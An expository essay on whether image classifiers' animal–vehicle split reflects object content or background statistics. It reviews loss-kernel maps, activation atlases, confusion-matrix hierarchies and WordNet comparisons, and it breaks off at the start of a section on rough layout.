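# Does the animal–vehicle split in image models reflect what objects are, or only the scenes they appear in?

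## The animal–vehicle split and what could produce it

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "horse" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled pictures. A trained network tends to represent pictures of different animals as similar to one another, and likewise pictures of different vehicles, with a gap between the two groups. This animal–vehicle split is an example of coarse category structure, the grouping of many fine classes into a few broad ones, which can appear in a model's internal similarities or in its errors.

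Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, examined the mistakes of networks that sort photographs into a thousand classes. More than 98% of the mistakes stayed within one of two groups: natural objects, such as plants and animals, or artefacts, such as vehicles and devices. This split is between natural and manufactured things, so animals against vehicles is only part of it. If the groups were equal in size and the mistakes were random, about half would have crossed from one group to the other.

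The animal–vehicle split could come from backgrounds rather than from a learned category like "animal", because people mostly photograph animals against grass and foliage, and vehicles against road, sky or water. A program that sorted pictures by how much green they contain would get many of them right without detecting any animals. Computer-vision researchers call grass, sky and the like "stuff", as opposed to "things", which have a definite size and shape. According to *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (2021), stuff is often, though not always, the important cue to whether a given object is in the picture.

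### Representations and distances

A computer stores a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three per pixel, for the strengths of red, green and blue. A neural network passes that list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies, adds and clips the numbers it receives to produce a new list, and the last layer's list has one score per class. Training adjusts the multipliers over many labelled pictures until the right class tends to get the highest score. A picture's representation at a given layer is the list of numbers that layer computes for it.

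Such a list can serve as the coordinates of a point, and then the dissimilarity of two pictures is a distance. For pictures $x$ and $y$ with representations $r(x)$ and $r(y)$, a common choice is the cosine distance,

$$d(x,y) = 1 - \frac{r(x)\cdot r(y)}{\lVert r(x)\rVert\,\lVert r(y)\rVert},$$

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. *THINGSvision*, a software toolbox for this kind of work, also offers the ordinary straight-line distance and one based on correlation.

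A dissimilarity matrix is a square table of the distances between every pair of pictures in a set, with zeros down the diagonal. If the pictures show a horse, a frog, a truck and a ship, in that order, the animal–vehicle split appears as two blocks of small distances, one for horse and frog and one for truck and ship, while the four distances between an animal and a vehicle are large.

Dissimilarity matrices also make it possible to compare systems whose parts can't be matched. Nobody knows which unit of a network corresponds to which neuron in a monkey, or to which unit of another network. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), described in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), avoids this problem by correlating the two systems' matrices instead of their raw activity. One of the matrices can also come from a hypothesis. *Mapping the dynamics of visual feature coding* used one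 matrix each for contrast, colour, spatial frequency and orientation, and compared each with brain responses moment by moment. The four features were practically uncorrelated across the study's 256 stimuli. In ordinary photographs, however, "has fur" and "stands on grass" are correlated, which limits what the same method can show about the animal–vehicle split.

### CIFAR-10, ImageNet and WordNet

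Most of the evidence comes from two image datasets. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size: six animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse) and four vehicles (aeroplane, automobile, ship, truck). It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, according to *Tree Variational Autoencoders* (2023). Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The images originally came from an automated collection of web search results, and nobody controlled the backgrounds.

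Even a simple network separates animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 fairly well. In *Distributional Generalization* (2020), a multilayer perceptron, which has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, distinguished the four vehicle classes from four animal classes (cat, deer, dog and frog) with about 8% error. The same network had about 37% error on the full ten-class task. The animal–vehicle task left out the horse and the bird, and the bird is the animal most likely to share a blue sky with the aeroplane. The 8% error may therefore be lower than it would have been if the task had included all ten classes.

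ImageNet is far larger, with more than 14 million pictures in over 20,000 categories, according to Alsallakh and colleagues. Most research uses a subset of 1,000 classes from a yearly competition, with about 1.2 million training pictures. The categories are nouns from WordNet, a database of English that arranges word meanings in a tree, with birds under vertebrates and vertebrates under organisms. The 1,000 classes are leaves of this tree, and researchers often measure how similar two classes are in meaning by how close they are in the tree.

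A classifier in ordinary training is never given the category tree. Its labels form a flat list, in which "horse" differs from "deer" exactly as much as it differs from "truck". If the network represents horses as more like deer than trucks, that similarity must come from the pictures and the way the network processes them. This makes the split interesting but also ambiguous, because the pictures contain meadows as well as horses, and the similarity could come from either.

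Agreement with WordNet does not show that the split reflects what objects are, because neighbours in the tree often share colouring and surroundings too. *Unsupervised visualization of image datasets using contrastive learning* (2022) maps CIFAR-100, a sister collection with a hundred classes, using a method that learns without labels. Animals landed mostly on one side of the map and man-made objects on the other. The class "forest" landed beside the pine, oak, maple and willow trees, which the paper attributes to forests being close to trees "both semantically and in terms of the image statistics". Either kind of closeness could explain the placement, and the map cannot distinguish between them. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, likewise found a split of "animals" from "things" on ImageNet that agrees with WordNet, in a map where neighbouring pictures often share colour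 and texture as well.

### Four sources

The animal–vehicle split has four possible sources, because the information behind it can lie in the object or the background, and can be either a pixel statistic or something that requires recognition. The usual question, whether the split is semantic or low-level, combines these two distinctions. People tend to pair "semantic" with the object and "low-level" with the background, but both kinds of information can come from either place. A model could recognise a horse or the meadow behind it, and it could also pick up the brown of the horse's coat or the green of the grass as pixel statistics.

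Object statistics are measurable patterns in an object's own pixels. Fur is often brown and finely textured, while vehicle paint is smooth and may be bright red. A network could place deer near dogs because both are often brown.

Object content is information about what an object is that stays the same when its colour, texture, pose, background or style of depiction changes. A black ink drawing of a horse on white paper has no brown coat or surrounding field, but people still recognise the horse easily. A network with object content for horses would represent the drawing the same way it represents photographs of horses.

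Background statistics are the same kind of regularity as object statistics, but they come from the pixels around the object. Grass and leaves give a picture a green average colour and a lot of fine detail, and open sky gives it a large smooth area at the top.

Background content is recognition of what the surroundings are, as distinct from their colour or texture. A meadow is still a meadow when snow turns it white. A network that grouped horses with cows because both stand in meadows, including snowy ones, would be doing something fairly sophisticated, but it would still be relying on the background instead of the animals.

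*COCO-Stuff* (2016), an image collection with labels for surroundings as well as objects, gives an example of how easily cues from an object and its scene mix. A metal thing in the sky is probably an aeroplane, and a metal thing in the water is probably a boat. The background helps to tell one vehicle from the other, but the metal surface, a property of the object itself, rules out animals such as a gull or a dolphin.

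The difference between statistic and content is one of degree. Average colour is clearly a statistic and the inked horse is clearly content, but eyes, legs and wheels lie in between. A simple detector can find an eye, which is a small pattern of dark and light, yet it is hardly an accident that animals have eyes and lorries do not. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) describes a system by Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge that cuts a picture into tiny patches and classifies each patch directly, without first combining them into larger shapes. Such local features are enough to classify images. Alsallakh and colleagues found a similar mixture within a single class. The detectors that mattered most for "strawberry" in one network responded to red objects, to dotted or bumpy ones, and to roughly triangular natural objects. They also found pose detectors that responded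 strongly to both wheeled vehicles and mammals, so a feature can be more complex than colour and still not separate the two groups.

### The deflationary reading, strong and weak

The deflationary reading is that the split follows background and scene statistics and carries no information about what the object is. Scene statistics are measurable regularities of whole pictures, such as average colour, rough layout and energy at each spatial frequency (fineness of detail). In the strong form of this reading, the split comes entirely from the background, so animals and vehicles would not separate at all if their surroundings were equalised. In the weak form, background only contributes to the split, so almost any shrinkage or shift when the surroundings change would confirm it.

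*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework that makes this difference precise. Its example is a search for the brain's response to the ripeness of apples. If the experimenters use a variety that is red when ripe and green when unripe, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. They can tell the two apart by using a variety that can be green when ripe.

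For the present question, let $s$ be the broad category (animal or vehicle), $n$ the surroundings, and $r$ a picture's position along the direction that separates the two groups in the model. The entropy $H(s)$ measures the uncertainty about $s$, and the mutual information $I(s;r)$ measures how much of that uncertainty $r$ removes. What Pohl and colleagues call conditional sensitivity is

$$\frac{I(s;r\mid n)}{H(s\mid n)},$$

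the share of the uncertainty about the category that $r$ removes when the surroundings are already given. The strong deflationary reading amounts to the claim that this share is zero. The weak form concerns a different quantity, invariance:

$$1 - \frac{I(n;r\mid s)}{H(r\mid s)}.$$

It equals 1 when the surroundings make no difference to $r$ within animals or within vehicles. Under the weak form, it is below 1. Both claims could be false, or only the strong one could be.

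If every meadow in a collection contained an animal and every road a vehicle, $H(s\mid n)$, the denominator of conditional sensitivity, would be zero and the fraction would be undefined. No analysis of that collection could tell the readings apart. Telling them apart requires finding or making images that break the pattern, such as a cow on a road.

Some evidence that sounds deflationary supports only the weak form of the deflationary view. *Time for a Background Check!* (2020) found that an ordinary ImageNet network still labelled many pictures correctly with the object whited out, and took this as a reason to question whether such networks learn "fundamental semantics". But a network that relies on the grass when the horse is whited out may still rely mostly on the horse when it is visible.

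If the split survives a change of background, the strong form of the scene explanation fails, but the model may still be responding to a visual feature such as brown fur rather than to what the object is. Scene statistics can also include the object itself. The average colour of a whole photograph includes the object's pixels, so if average colour predicts the category, either the grass or the animal's coat could be responsible.

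### What abstraction would have to mean

"Semantic abstraction" also needs a testable definition. A workable one is that the split shows semantic abstraction to the extent that it depends on the content of the objects. To test this, a researcher finds the direction that separates animals from vehicles in ordinary photographs, then applies it unchanged to pictures with a different colour, texture, pose, background or style of depiction. If the direction still sorts the new pictures well above chance, the split has survived that change. If sorting falls to chance when colour is removed, the split depended on colour. This definition does not require the network to understand what an animal is.

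A stricter version of the test leaves out whole classes, because a network might respond to horses and to frogs separately, without representing anything they share. If the researcher fits the direction without any frogs or ships, and frogs still fall on the same side as horses and ships on the same side as trucks, the case for a broad category is stronger.

Four kinds of test picture distinguish between the possible sources of the split: a cow on a road, a car in a meadow, a line drawing on blank paper, and a phase-scrambled photograph. Any photograph is a sum of wave patterns, some broad and some fine. Phase scrambling keeps the strength of each wave but shifts its position at random. The result has the same average colour and the same energy at each spatial frequency as the original, but looks something like coloured fog. The table gives the side on which each picture should fall if one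 source alone produced the split.

| Source of the split | Cow on a road | Car in a meadow | Line drawing of a horse | Phase-scrambled cow in a meadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object statistics | Animal | Vehicle | Unclear, as fur colour and texture are gone | Leans animal |
| Object content | Animal | Vehicle | Animal | Neither |
| Background statistics | Vehicle | Animal | Same side as a drawn truck | Animal |
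| Background content | Vehicle | Animal | Same side as a drawn truck | Neither |

The cow and car pictures separate the effect of the object from that of the background, but not the effect of image statistics from that of content. The drawing and the scrambled photograph help with the second distinction, but imperfectly. A drawn truck has more straight lines and right angles than a drawn horse, so drawing preserves one object statistic. Scrambling destroys a picture's layout along with its content, so it would also remove a split that depended on smooth sky above and grey road below. A real network probably draws on several sources at once, in which case how far each picture moves matters more than which side it lands on.

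### Present in the picture, present in the model, used by the model

People who argue about the split often conflate three claims: that the picture contains some information, that the model's representation contains it, and that the model uses it to produce its output.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, trained networks on backgrounds without objects. The networks reached about 40–50% accuracy over nine classes, compared with 11% for guessing. Backgrounds therefore contain information about the class, but this doesn't show that a network that sees the whole image relies on them to the same degree.

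Finding information about animals in a model's late layers is a weaker result than it sounds, because all of that information was already in the pixels. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, each processing step can keep or lose information about the original scene but can't add any. Pohl and colleagues make the same point about brains, where a sophisticated enough decoder can read an object's category from early visual areas. Later stages differ from earlier ones in how much of their activity the category accounts for, and in how little their response changes when the object turns or the light shifts. What matters for the split is therefore how simple a method can read out the category, and whether that method still works on the cow on the road.

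Pohl and colleagues hold that correlations cannot establish whether the brain uses the information an area carries, because that information may have spilled over from another area and have no effect on behaviour. Convincing evidence comes from intervention. In monkeys, electrically stimulating neurons tuned to one direction of motion biased the animals' reports towards that direction. Interventions are easier in artificial networks. A researcher can test whether the output depends on the background by swapping the background and checking whether the label changes. Pushing the representation itself along the animal–vehicle direction tests whether the output depends on the split. The output could depend on only one of the two.

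On their own, dissimilarity matrices and RSA show only that information is present in a representation, and they can mislead about how much of the representation it takes up. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes an experiment with many small networks, each trained to output two features of varying difficulty. Ideally, RSA would rate networks with the same two tasks as most alike, followed by networks with one task in common. The actual pattern was substantially distorted because a feature's share of the representation depends partly on how simple it is and when the network learned it, not only on the network's tasks. The same bias could affect a wide gap between animals and vehicles in a dissimilarity matrix. For example, greenness could account for much of the distance between a frog and a truck because it is easy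 to compute, even if the label depends mostly on something else.

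## What maps of trained networks show

A dissimilarity matrix for 10,000 pictures has about 50 million distinct entries, too many to read. Researchers therefore turn such matrices into maps, where each picture is a dot and pictures that the network represents similarly lie close together. The separation of animals from artefacts is easy to see on these maps, but it is much harder to work out which of the four sources produced it. The map that Adam and colleagues drew in 2025 is useful here because they also reported what neighbouring pictures have in common and how the result changes with the settings.

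### How the loss kernel works

Many maps compare pictures by their representations. Adam and colleagues instead compare them by how small changes to a network's weights, the multipliers that training adjusts, affect its loss on each picture. The loss is high when the network gives the correct label a low score. If the same changes raise the loss on two pictures, the network probably relies on the same weights for both.

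The method begins with many altered copies of the trained network. Let $w^*$ be the trained weights and $L(w)$ the total loss on the training set for weights $w$. The copies are random draws from the distribution

$$p(w) \propto \exp(-\beta L(w))\,\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right).$$

The first factor makes copies with high overall loss unlikely, so most copies still work as classifiers. The second makes copies with weights far from the originals unlikely. The localisation strength $\gamma$ sets how tightly the copies cluster around the trained network. To generate the copies, a program starts at $w^*$ and takes many small steps, each combining a move towards lower loss, a pull back towards $w^*$ and random noise. For ImageNet, the researchers ran 15 of these random walks and kept 500 copies from each, 7,500 in total.

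The program then records the loss $\ell(z;w)$ on every picture $z$ under every copy. The loss kernel of two pictures is the covariance of their losses across the copies:

$$K(z,z') = \mathrm{Cov}_{w}\left[\ell(z;w),\,\ell(z';w)\right].$$

It is positive if the two losses tend to rise and fall together. Some pictures have losses that swing more than others, so the researchers usually work with a normalised form,

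$$R(z,z') = \frac{K(z,z')}{\sqrt{K(z,z)\,K(z',z')}},$$

which is an ordinary correlation between −1 and 1. The distance between two pictures is $1-R$. A standard program called UMAP uses these distances to place the dots, trying to keep each picture close to its nearest neighbours. UMAP is less faithful over long distances, so the width of a gap on the map means little.

If one altered copy has a damaged fur detector, its loss will rise on dogs and bears and hardly change on trucks. If another copy has a damaged grass detector, and the network uses grass to recognise cows and horses, its loss will rise on both of those. The kernel records a correlation in either case, but not which detector caused it.

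The kernel has one advantage over a matrix of representations because it is built from the loss, so information that the network represents but doesn't use should have little effect on it. But Adam and colleagues caution that it reveals correlation, not causation, and recommend using it to generate hypotheses for more targeted experiments.

They first tried the method on a case where they knew roughly what to expect. They trained a small network on two tasks, addition and division modulo 97 (arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 97, as hours do at 12). If the network used entirely separate weights for the two tasks, the probability distribution above would factor into two independent parts, and the covariance between an addition problem and a division problem would be exactly zero. The measured covariances between tasks were close to zero, and the map had a cluster for each task, plus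 a small one for problems that divide zero by another number.

This is reassuring about the method, but the test has the same weakness as one that uses photographs of cows in meadows. The researchers gave each task its own input symbols to encourage separate mechanisms, so addition and division problems looked different before the network did any arithmetic. The clusters could therefore reflect the symbols as well as the operations.

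### Animals, things and fur coats

For the main experiment, Adam and colleagues used Inception-v1, a 2014 network design, and 10,000 random pictures from ImageNet's validation set, which is separate from the training pictures. The map shows a prominent split between animals and "things", with fruit and vegetables in between. On the animal side, a large cluster of dogs leads into other mammals, such as primates, and then into birds. Crustaceans and insects have their own regions. On the "things" side, musical instruments and cars form neighbourhoods.

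The split is not an artefact of UMAP, because the full table of correlations has blocks similar to those in a table of WordNet distances when its rows and columns are in WordNet order. The network's design alone does not produce the split either, since the kernel of an untrained network has no coherent structure.

Vehicles are only a small part of the "things" side, which also includes furniture, clothes and electronics. Many of these appear indoors or in product photographs on plain backgrounds. Backgrounds could therefore explain the split on the map in more ways than grass versus road, because the two sides also differ in how often the picture was taken outdoors.

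The nearest neighbours of individual pictures suggest several cues. A fluffy fur coat has fluffy animals among its closest matches. This match crosses the split, since the coat is a garment, and the shared texture belongs to the objects themselves. Dark brown dogs match other dark dogs, and light brown dogs match other light ones. Some pictures of electronics match other electronics on a white background, and cluttered rooms match other cluttered rooms. Of the four sources, the coat and the dogs point to object statistics, while the white backgrounds and the rooms point to the surroundings. The dogs and electronics also match in category, so object content could contribute to those matches too. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common each kind of match is.

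Pictures can also be close in the kernel without sharing any visible content. Adam and colleagues found that random noise in the network's last layer, which turns a representation into class scores, could make the losses on all pictures with the same label rise or fall together. The effect was so strong that ten steps of the random walk recovered the labels perfectly from an untrained network. To keep this from shaping the map, they deleted all links between pictures with the same label before using UMAP to find neighbours. This sensible correction makes the finer groups more convincing, because a terrier can now be placed near other dogs only through links to other breeds. But it removes only links between pictures with identical labels, so classes that the network often confuses could still be linked more weakly through the last layer.

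The second result comes from a network trained with 1,000 deliberately mislabelled pictures. These pictures formed a distinct cluster on the map, although the researchers had chosen them at random. They were alike in that the network had to memorise them, since no general feature could have led to the wrong labels. A region of the map can therefore reflect how the network handles a set of pictures, and this might be partly true of the animal region.

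### Changing the localisation strength

The most informative test of low-level cues in Adam and colleagues' paper varies $\gamma$. The researchers grouped pictures by colour, averaging the red, green and blue values over all pixels, then measured how much more often than chance neighbours shared a colour group. They did the same for nodes of the WordNet tree. At low $\gamma$, neighbours tended to match in colour. As $\gamma$ rose, colour matching fell and WordNet matching increased sharply. At $\gamma = 100$, blue pictures had notably low correlations with orange ones, but at $\gamma = 1{,}300$ the colour pattern was much more even.

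A higher $\gamma$ means smaller changes to the weights. If the second factor in the distribution acted alone, each weight would typically move by about $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$, which is 0.1 at $\gamma = 100$ and about 0.016 at 4,000, the value used for the main map. One possible explanation is that large changes disrupt colour detectors in the early layers, so the loss rises together on all pictures of a similar colour. Small changes may leave those detectors mostly intact and affect later features more. This is only a guess, and the kernel doesn't show where in the network the relevant weights are.

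The result is evidence against one crude version of the deflationary reading, that the WordNet structure is only a by-product of colour. Average colour explains which items are neighbours much less well at high $\gamma$ than at low $\gamma$, yet agreement with WordNet is stronger at high $\gamma$. If the structure came only from colour, that agreement should have weakened too.

The network contains both colour structure and taxonomic structure, and the analyst's choice of $\gamma$ determines which one dominates the map. Changing $\gamma$ alters the measurement but not the network, so a map dominated by taxonomy does not show that the network sorts by meaning rather than colour. If the analyst chooses $\gamma$ because it gives the best match to WordNet, that match is also worthless as independent evidence.

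A better reason to prefer high values of $\gamma$ is that the estimates settle faster there, and kernels computed at different high values are nearly identical, with the change levelling off between about 900 and 1,500. Neither fact depends on WordNet. But stable estimates could still reflect the backgrounds of the images rather than the objects in them.

The larger gap is that the test covers only average colour. Averaging discards the arrangement of a picture, so a blue sky above a grey road can have the same average as a grey cat on a blue sofa. It also ignores texture and fineness of detail, which help distinguish foliage from asphalt. A network that grouped summer and winter meadows together would show less colour matching, even if its grouping still depended entirely on the background. Average colour also mixes the object with its surroundings, so a fall in colour matching could mean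 that either the animals' coats or the meadows stopped mattering.

The same procedure could test these other cues by grouping pictures by their energy at each spatial frequency, by rough layout or by labelled surroundings, and plotting the matching for each against $\gamma$. If matching by surroundings fell as colour matching did while animals and things stayed apart, the background explanation would be much weaker. If it rose along with WordNet matching, the apparent move towards meaning could be a move from the colour of scenes to their type.

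### Taxonomic lift

To put a number on the agreement with WordNet, Adam and colleagues use a ratio that they call taxonomic lift. For each picture they take its 30 nearest neighbours with a different label. For each level of the WordNet tree, they then ask how often a neighbour shares an ancestor with the picture at that level, compared with a random pair of pictures:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{\Pr(\text{a neighbour shares an ancestor at this level})}{\Pr(\text{a random pair shares an ancestor at this level})}.$$

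Chance would give a lift of 1. The researchers computed separate curves for classes at different depths in the tree, because some branches of WordNet are much deeper than others. Lift was above 1 and was larger for deeper, more specific classes. It peaked at intermediate levels and tapered off towards both the root and the leaves.

The measure has little room to move at the level that matters for the animal–thing split. About 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are animals. Treating everything else as a single group, two random pictures fall on the same side with probability

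$$0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52.$$

Even if every neighbour were on the correct side, the lift would be only $1/0.52$, or about 1.9. At a finer level that divided the pictures into 50 equal groups, random pairs would match 2% of the time and the lift could reach 50. The low values near the root are therefore mostly due to this low maximum and don't suggest that the broad split is weak. The paper also attributes the taper to ancestors that are too coarse.

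High values at intermediate levels don't suggest that the animal–vehicle split is deep either. They mainly reflect groupings such as dogs or birds. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, so a dog picture has many close relatives with other labels. At the coarsest level, if a network used only surroundings and this put 75% of neighbours on the right side, its lift would be $0.75/0.52$, or about 1.4, which is comfortably above chance and not very far from the ceiling.

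A more useful figure for the coarse split would be the plain percentage of neighbours on the same side, alongside the same percentage for a map built from simple image statistics. The difference would show how much the network adds.

### Maps of errors

The idea that networks recover a tree of classes is older than the loss kernel. In 2017, Alsallakh and colleagues built a display from a confusion matrix, which counts how often a network mistakes each class for each other class. They hid the correct answers and reordered the rows and columns to put classes with similar mistakes next to each other. Two large blocks, natural objects and artefacts, then appeared along the diagonal, with smaller blocks inside them. Sorting the classes by WordNet instead gave the same grouping.

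Deep learning may not be necessary for this structure to appear. Alsallakh and colleagues note that Deng and colleagues made a similar observation in 2010 when they compared several classifiers on ImageNet, two years before deep networks began to dominate the competition. If older methods with hand-designed features confused the same kinds of classes, much of the hierarchy must be detectable from fairly simple properties of the pictures.

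Alsallakh and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which can only weigh and add features, on the output of individual layers. Features from early layers separated the broad groups almost as well as the network's final output did, but separating narrow groups required deeper layers. Early layers detect fairly simple visual patterns, so this also suggests that image statistics are enough for a coarse split, without recognition of content. The result does not show whether those statistics come from the object or the scene, because an early layer responds to both fur and foliage. It also shows only that the information is available early, and the final layers could reach the same grouping in a different way.

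The 2017 study went further than most maps in identifying cues. It looked for neurons that responded strongly to one group of classes and weakly to all others, then examined the pictures that activated them. Shape and pose often distinguished birds, mammals and insects from one another. Background features helped distinguish fishes and geological formations. Colour detectors and some texture detectors tended to respond to classes that didn't form a group. No neuron separated all the "devices" from the other classes. The network seemed to use different features for each device, which is hard to reconcile with a single learned category of artefacts, at least at the level of individual neurons.

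Converting the validation pictures to greyscale tests the role of colour more directly. The group-level score for wheeled vehicles fell by only 3 percentage points, and the score for electronic equipment didn't change. Greyscale removes the colour of the road and sky as well as the colour of the car, so neither can have been essential for keeping vehicles in their group. Scores for food fell much further, by 60 points for fruit and 67 for prepared dishes. The network often confused food with tableware, cookware and containers, so some food pictures crossed from the natural side to the artefact side. This may be related to the position of fruit and vegetables between the animals and the things on the loss-kernel map. Scores for some artefacts also fell sharply. Lifeboats, for example, had a particular colour in the training pictures, and their score fell by 84 points.

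Alsallakh and colleagues also rotated every picture by 90 degrees. Accuracy fell by 55 points for vehicles, 45 for hoofed mammals and only 4 for invertebrates. They attribute the difference to pose, since cars and horses nearly always appear upright in training pictures, while insects appear at all angles. But rotating a picture also rotates the background, including the sky and the road. A network that relied on scene layout would show a similar drop for vehicles, so the test supports the idea that the network uses orientation but doesn't establish whether it uses the object's or the scene's.

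### The activation atlas

Both kinds of map treat each photograph as a unit, so they can't show an animal and the meadow behind it separately. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), by Shan Carter and colleagues, describes a map whose units are patches of photographs, which comes closer to separating object from background.

The researchers passed a million ImageNet pictures through Inception-v1. At a given layer, the network computes a list of numbers for each overlapping patch of a picture. The researchers kept the list for one random patch per picture, used UMAP to place the million lists on a plane, and divided the plane into a grid. For each grid cell, they averaged the lists and generated a synthetic image that would produce that average. They also estimated which class labels the patches in the cell supported most.

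In a middle layer, one corner of the atlas holds what look like generic parts of mammals: eyes, fur and noses. Below it are the backs of four-legged animals, then legs and feet on various types of ground, and then ground with no animal on it, where sand and rock gradually give way to beaches and open water. The network therefore has features for animal parts that lie apart from its features for surroundings. This doesn't fit well with the view that the animal–vehicle split reflects only scenes. The eye and fur features could still reflect only the visual statistics of objects, and the atlas includes no drawings or unusual styles that would test whether they reflect anything more.

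The atlas also shows that surroundings contribute to animal labels. Patches of water with no trace of an animal support "starfish", "sea lion" and "stingray", and "hippopotamus" appears in the same region. Bare ground supports "ant", but also "doormat". Background blur may matter too, since foliage tends to be blurrier in close-up photographs of insects than in photographs of monkeys.

Yet these background cues often don't separate animals from vehicles. In a slightly later layer, windows, cranes and water are evidence for "fireboat", and water or buildings in the background make it easy to tell a fireboat from a streetcar. Because water is also evidence for several animals, it helps the network choose among vehicles and among animals, but it isn't enough to tell the two groups apart. Evidence that a network uses backgrounds to choose between particular classes is therefore weaker evidence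 about the animal–vehicle split than it may seem.

A local pattern on an artefact can also serve as evidence for an animal. The researchers found a detector that responded to both the red stitching on a baseball and the teeth and pink mouth of a shark. Pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the top label to "great white shark". Across ten such pairings of patch and class, each tested on 1,000 photographs, the patch produced the intended label about two times in five.

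The paper warns that an atlas's layout can be very sensitive to UMAP's settings, and that atlases of two different models are not comparable. The estimates of which labels a patch supports are also approximate for all but the last layers. The atlas, the loss-kernel map and much of the 2017 study use the same network design, Inception-v1, which is called GoogLeNet in the 2017 paper. Their agreement is therefore not three independent confirmations. It is some evidence about that design, but little about the much larger models built since 2014.

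### Structure that the labels did not ask for

An experiment by Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, helps to rule out the possibility that all these groupings reflect the labels more than the pictures. They trained networks on images from 52 ImageNet classes but labelled the images only with 13 broader groups, such as "bird", "furniture" and "wheeled vehicle", with four classes in each. After training, they clustered the representations within each group and checked how well the clusters matched the four original classes.

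In a second version, Nguyen and Kornblith assigned the 52 classes to the 13 groups at random, so a single label might cover unrelated things, such as a bird and a piece of furniture. The original classes became much easier to recover from the representations than in the natural grouping, where classes under one label overlapped more. The networks learned to give unrelated classes the same output while keeping them apart internally. The researchers suggest that pictures within a natural group look alike, so a network can use shared features for the whole group, whereas a random group forces it to learn separate features for each class.

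This supports the view that similarity inside a network depends on what the pictures show, but it doesn't settle whether representations of birds overlap because of beaks and wings or because of branches and sky.

A network of the widely used ResNet-50 design named the correct group for 92.2% of pictures when the groups were natural and 88.3% when they were random. Networks can evidently learn a broad random grouping almost as well as a natural one. High accuracy on "animal or vehicle" therefore can't establish that a network has an abstract category of animals, since it could have memorised which classes are animals.

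Nguyen and Kornblith also trained the same design several times from different random starting points. The clusters matched the true classes about equally well each time, but which pictures were grouped together varied a great deal between runs, so readers of a map should be cautious about small neighbourhoods. However, this finding concerns clusters within a broad group, and a split as large as the one between animals and things may well be more stable.

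### Why agreement with WordNet can't settle the matter

Several of these maps were checked against WordNet, where neighbouring categories often look alike. *Not just a matter of semantics* (2018) compared five measures of similarity in WordNet with five measures of visual similarity. The two kinds of similarity were correlated, beyond what would follow simply from different classes looking different. A purely visual system should therefore agree with WordNet to some extent, even without access to meaning.

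*A Visual Embedding for the Unsupervised Extraction of Abstract Semantics* (2015) interprets such agreement more generously. For each image class, the researchers ranked all the other classes by how similar a network's representations were, and by closeness in WordNet, using nine measures, and found that the rankings were correlated. The paper takes this as evidence that the representations contain a large amount of semantic information, and finds the correlation especially interesting because WordNet contains nothing about colour pattern, proportion or context. But classes in the same WordNet branch can share contexts even though WordNet doesn't list them, as the background features that Alsallakh and colleagues found for fishes illustrate.

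A simple calculation shows how far the overlap could go. Suppose that a network's similarities depend on scenes alone, apart from unrelated noise. Let $r_{MS}$ be the correlation between the network's similarities and scene similarity, and $r_{SW}$ the correlation between scene similarity and WordNet similarity. If the relationships are linear, the network's correlation with WordNet will be

$$r_{MW} = r_{MS}\,r_{SW}.$$

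With invented correlations of 0.8 and 0.5, the network would correlate with WordNet at 0.4 without using any information about objects. Object appearance, such as fur or metal, could produce the same correlation as scenes such as meadows or roads. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to also measure scene similarity and correct for it.

The calculation also suggests that a pair of classes on a map is informative only if the two are close in meaning or in setting, but not both. *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (2015) compares the classes closest to a given class in a network with those closest to it in WordNet. The two sets were similar for "Egyptian cat" but very different for "mushroom" and "red wine". The network also placed "soccer ball" close to "football helmet", which is far from it in WordNet. Even this pair is ambiguous between object and scene, because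 balls and helmets are both rounded and both appear on playing fields.

Grey whales would make a cleaner test, because they are close to elephants in WordNet but are photographed in water, like fireboats. If whales lay near elephants on a map, neither the background nor an obvious similarity of outline would explain it. If they lay near fireboats, the water would be the first explanation to consider, although whales and boats could also be grouped because both appear as large dark shapes at the surface.

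## How much image statistics alone can tell animals from vehicles

Correcting a map for scene similarity requires a measure of that similarity. A second trained network is a risky choice because it might recognise the animals as well as the meadows around them. Statistics that a fixed formula computes from the pixels are safer, and they also allow a test without any trained image network. If they are enough to separate animals from vehicles, a network could have learned to use them. If even a good selection of them falls well short, simple statistics can't fully explain the split.

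### The amplitude spectrum

A photograph can be broken down into wave patterns. Each wave has a spatial frequency $f$ (the number of light-to-dark cycles it completes across the picture), an orientation $\theta$, an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The amplitude spectrum lists the amplitudes of all the waves but not their phases. Some studies use the power spectrum, which lists the squared amplitudes.

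Coarse patterns are much stronger than fine ones in most photographs. A common approximation is

$$A(f,\theta) \approx \frac{c(\theta)}{f^{\,a(\theta)}},$$

where $c$ is the overall strength at a given orientation and $a$ is the rate at which strength falls as detail gets finer. The exponent is usually close to 1, so doubling the frequency roughly halves the amplitude.

An edge contributes most to the waves that change across it. A horizon is one long horizontal edge, and the walls, kerbs and lamp posts of a street add many more horizontal and vertical edges, so photographs of streets have extra energy at those two orientations. Leaves and stems have edges in all directions, so their energy is spread more evenly across orientations, with a lot of it at high frequencies.

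This suggests a crude rule that strong horizontals and verticals indicate a vehicle. Exceptions are easy to find. A gull and a ship can appear against the same horizon, and an aeroplane may have only smooth sky around it. The vehicle's own straight edges also add to the spectrum.

### Adding a rough layout

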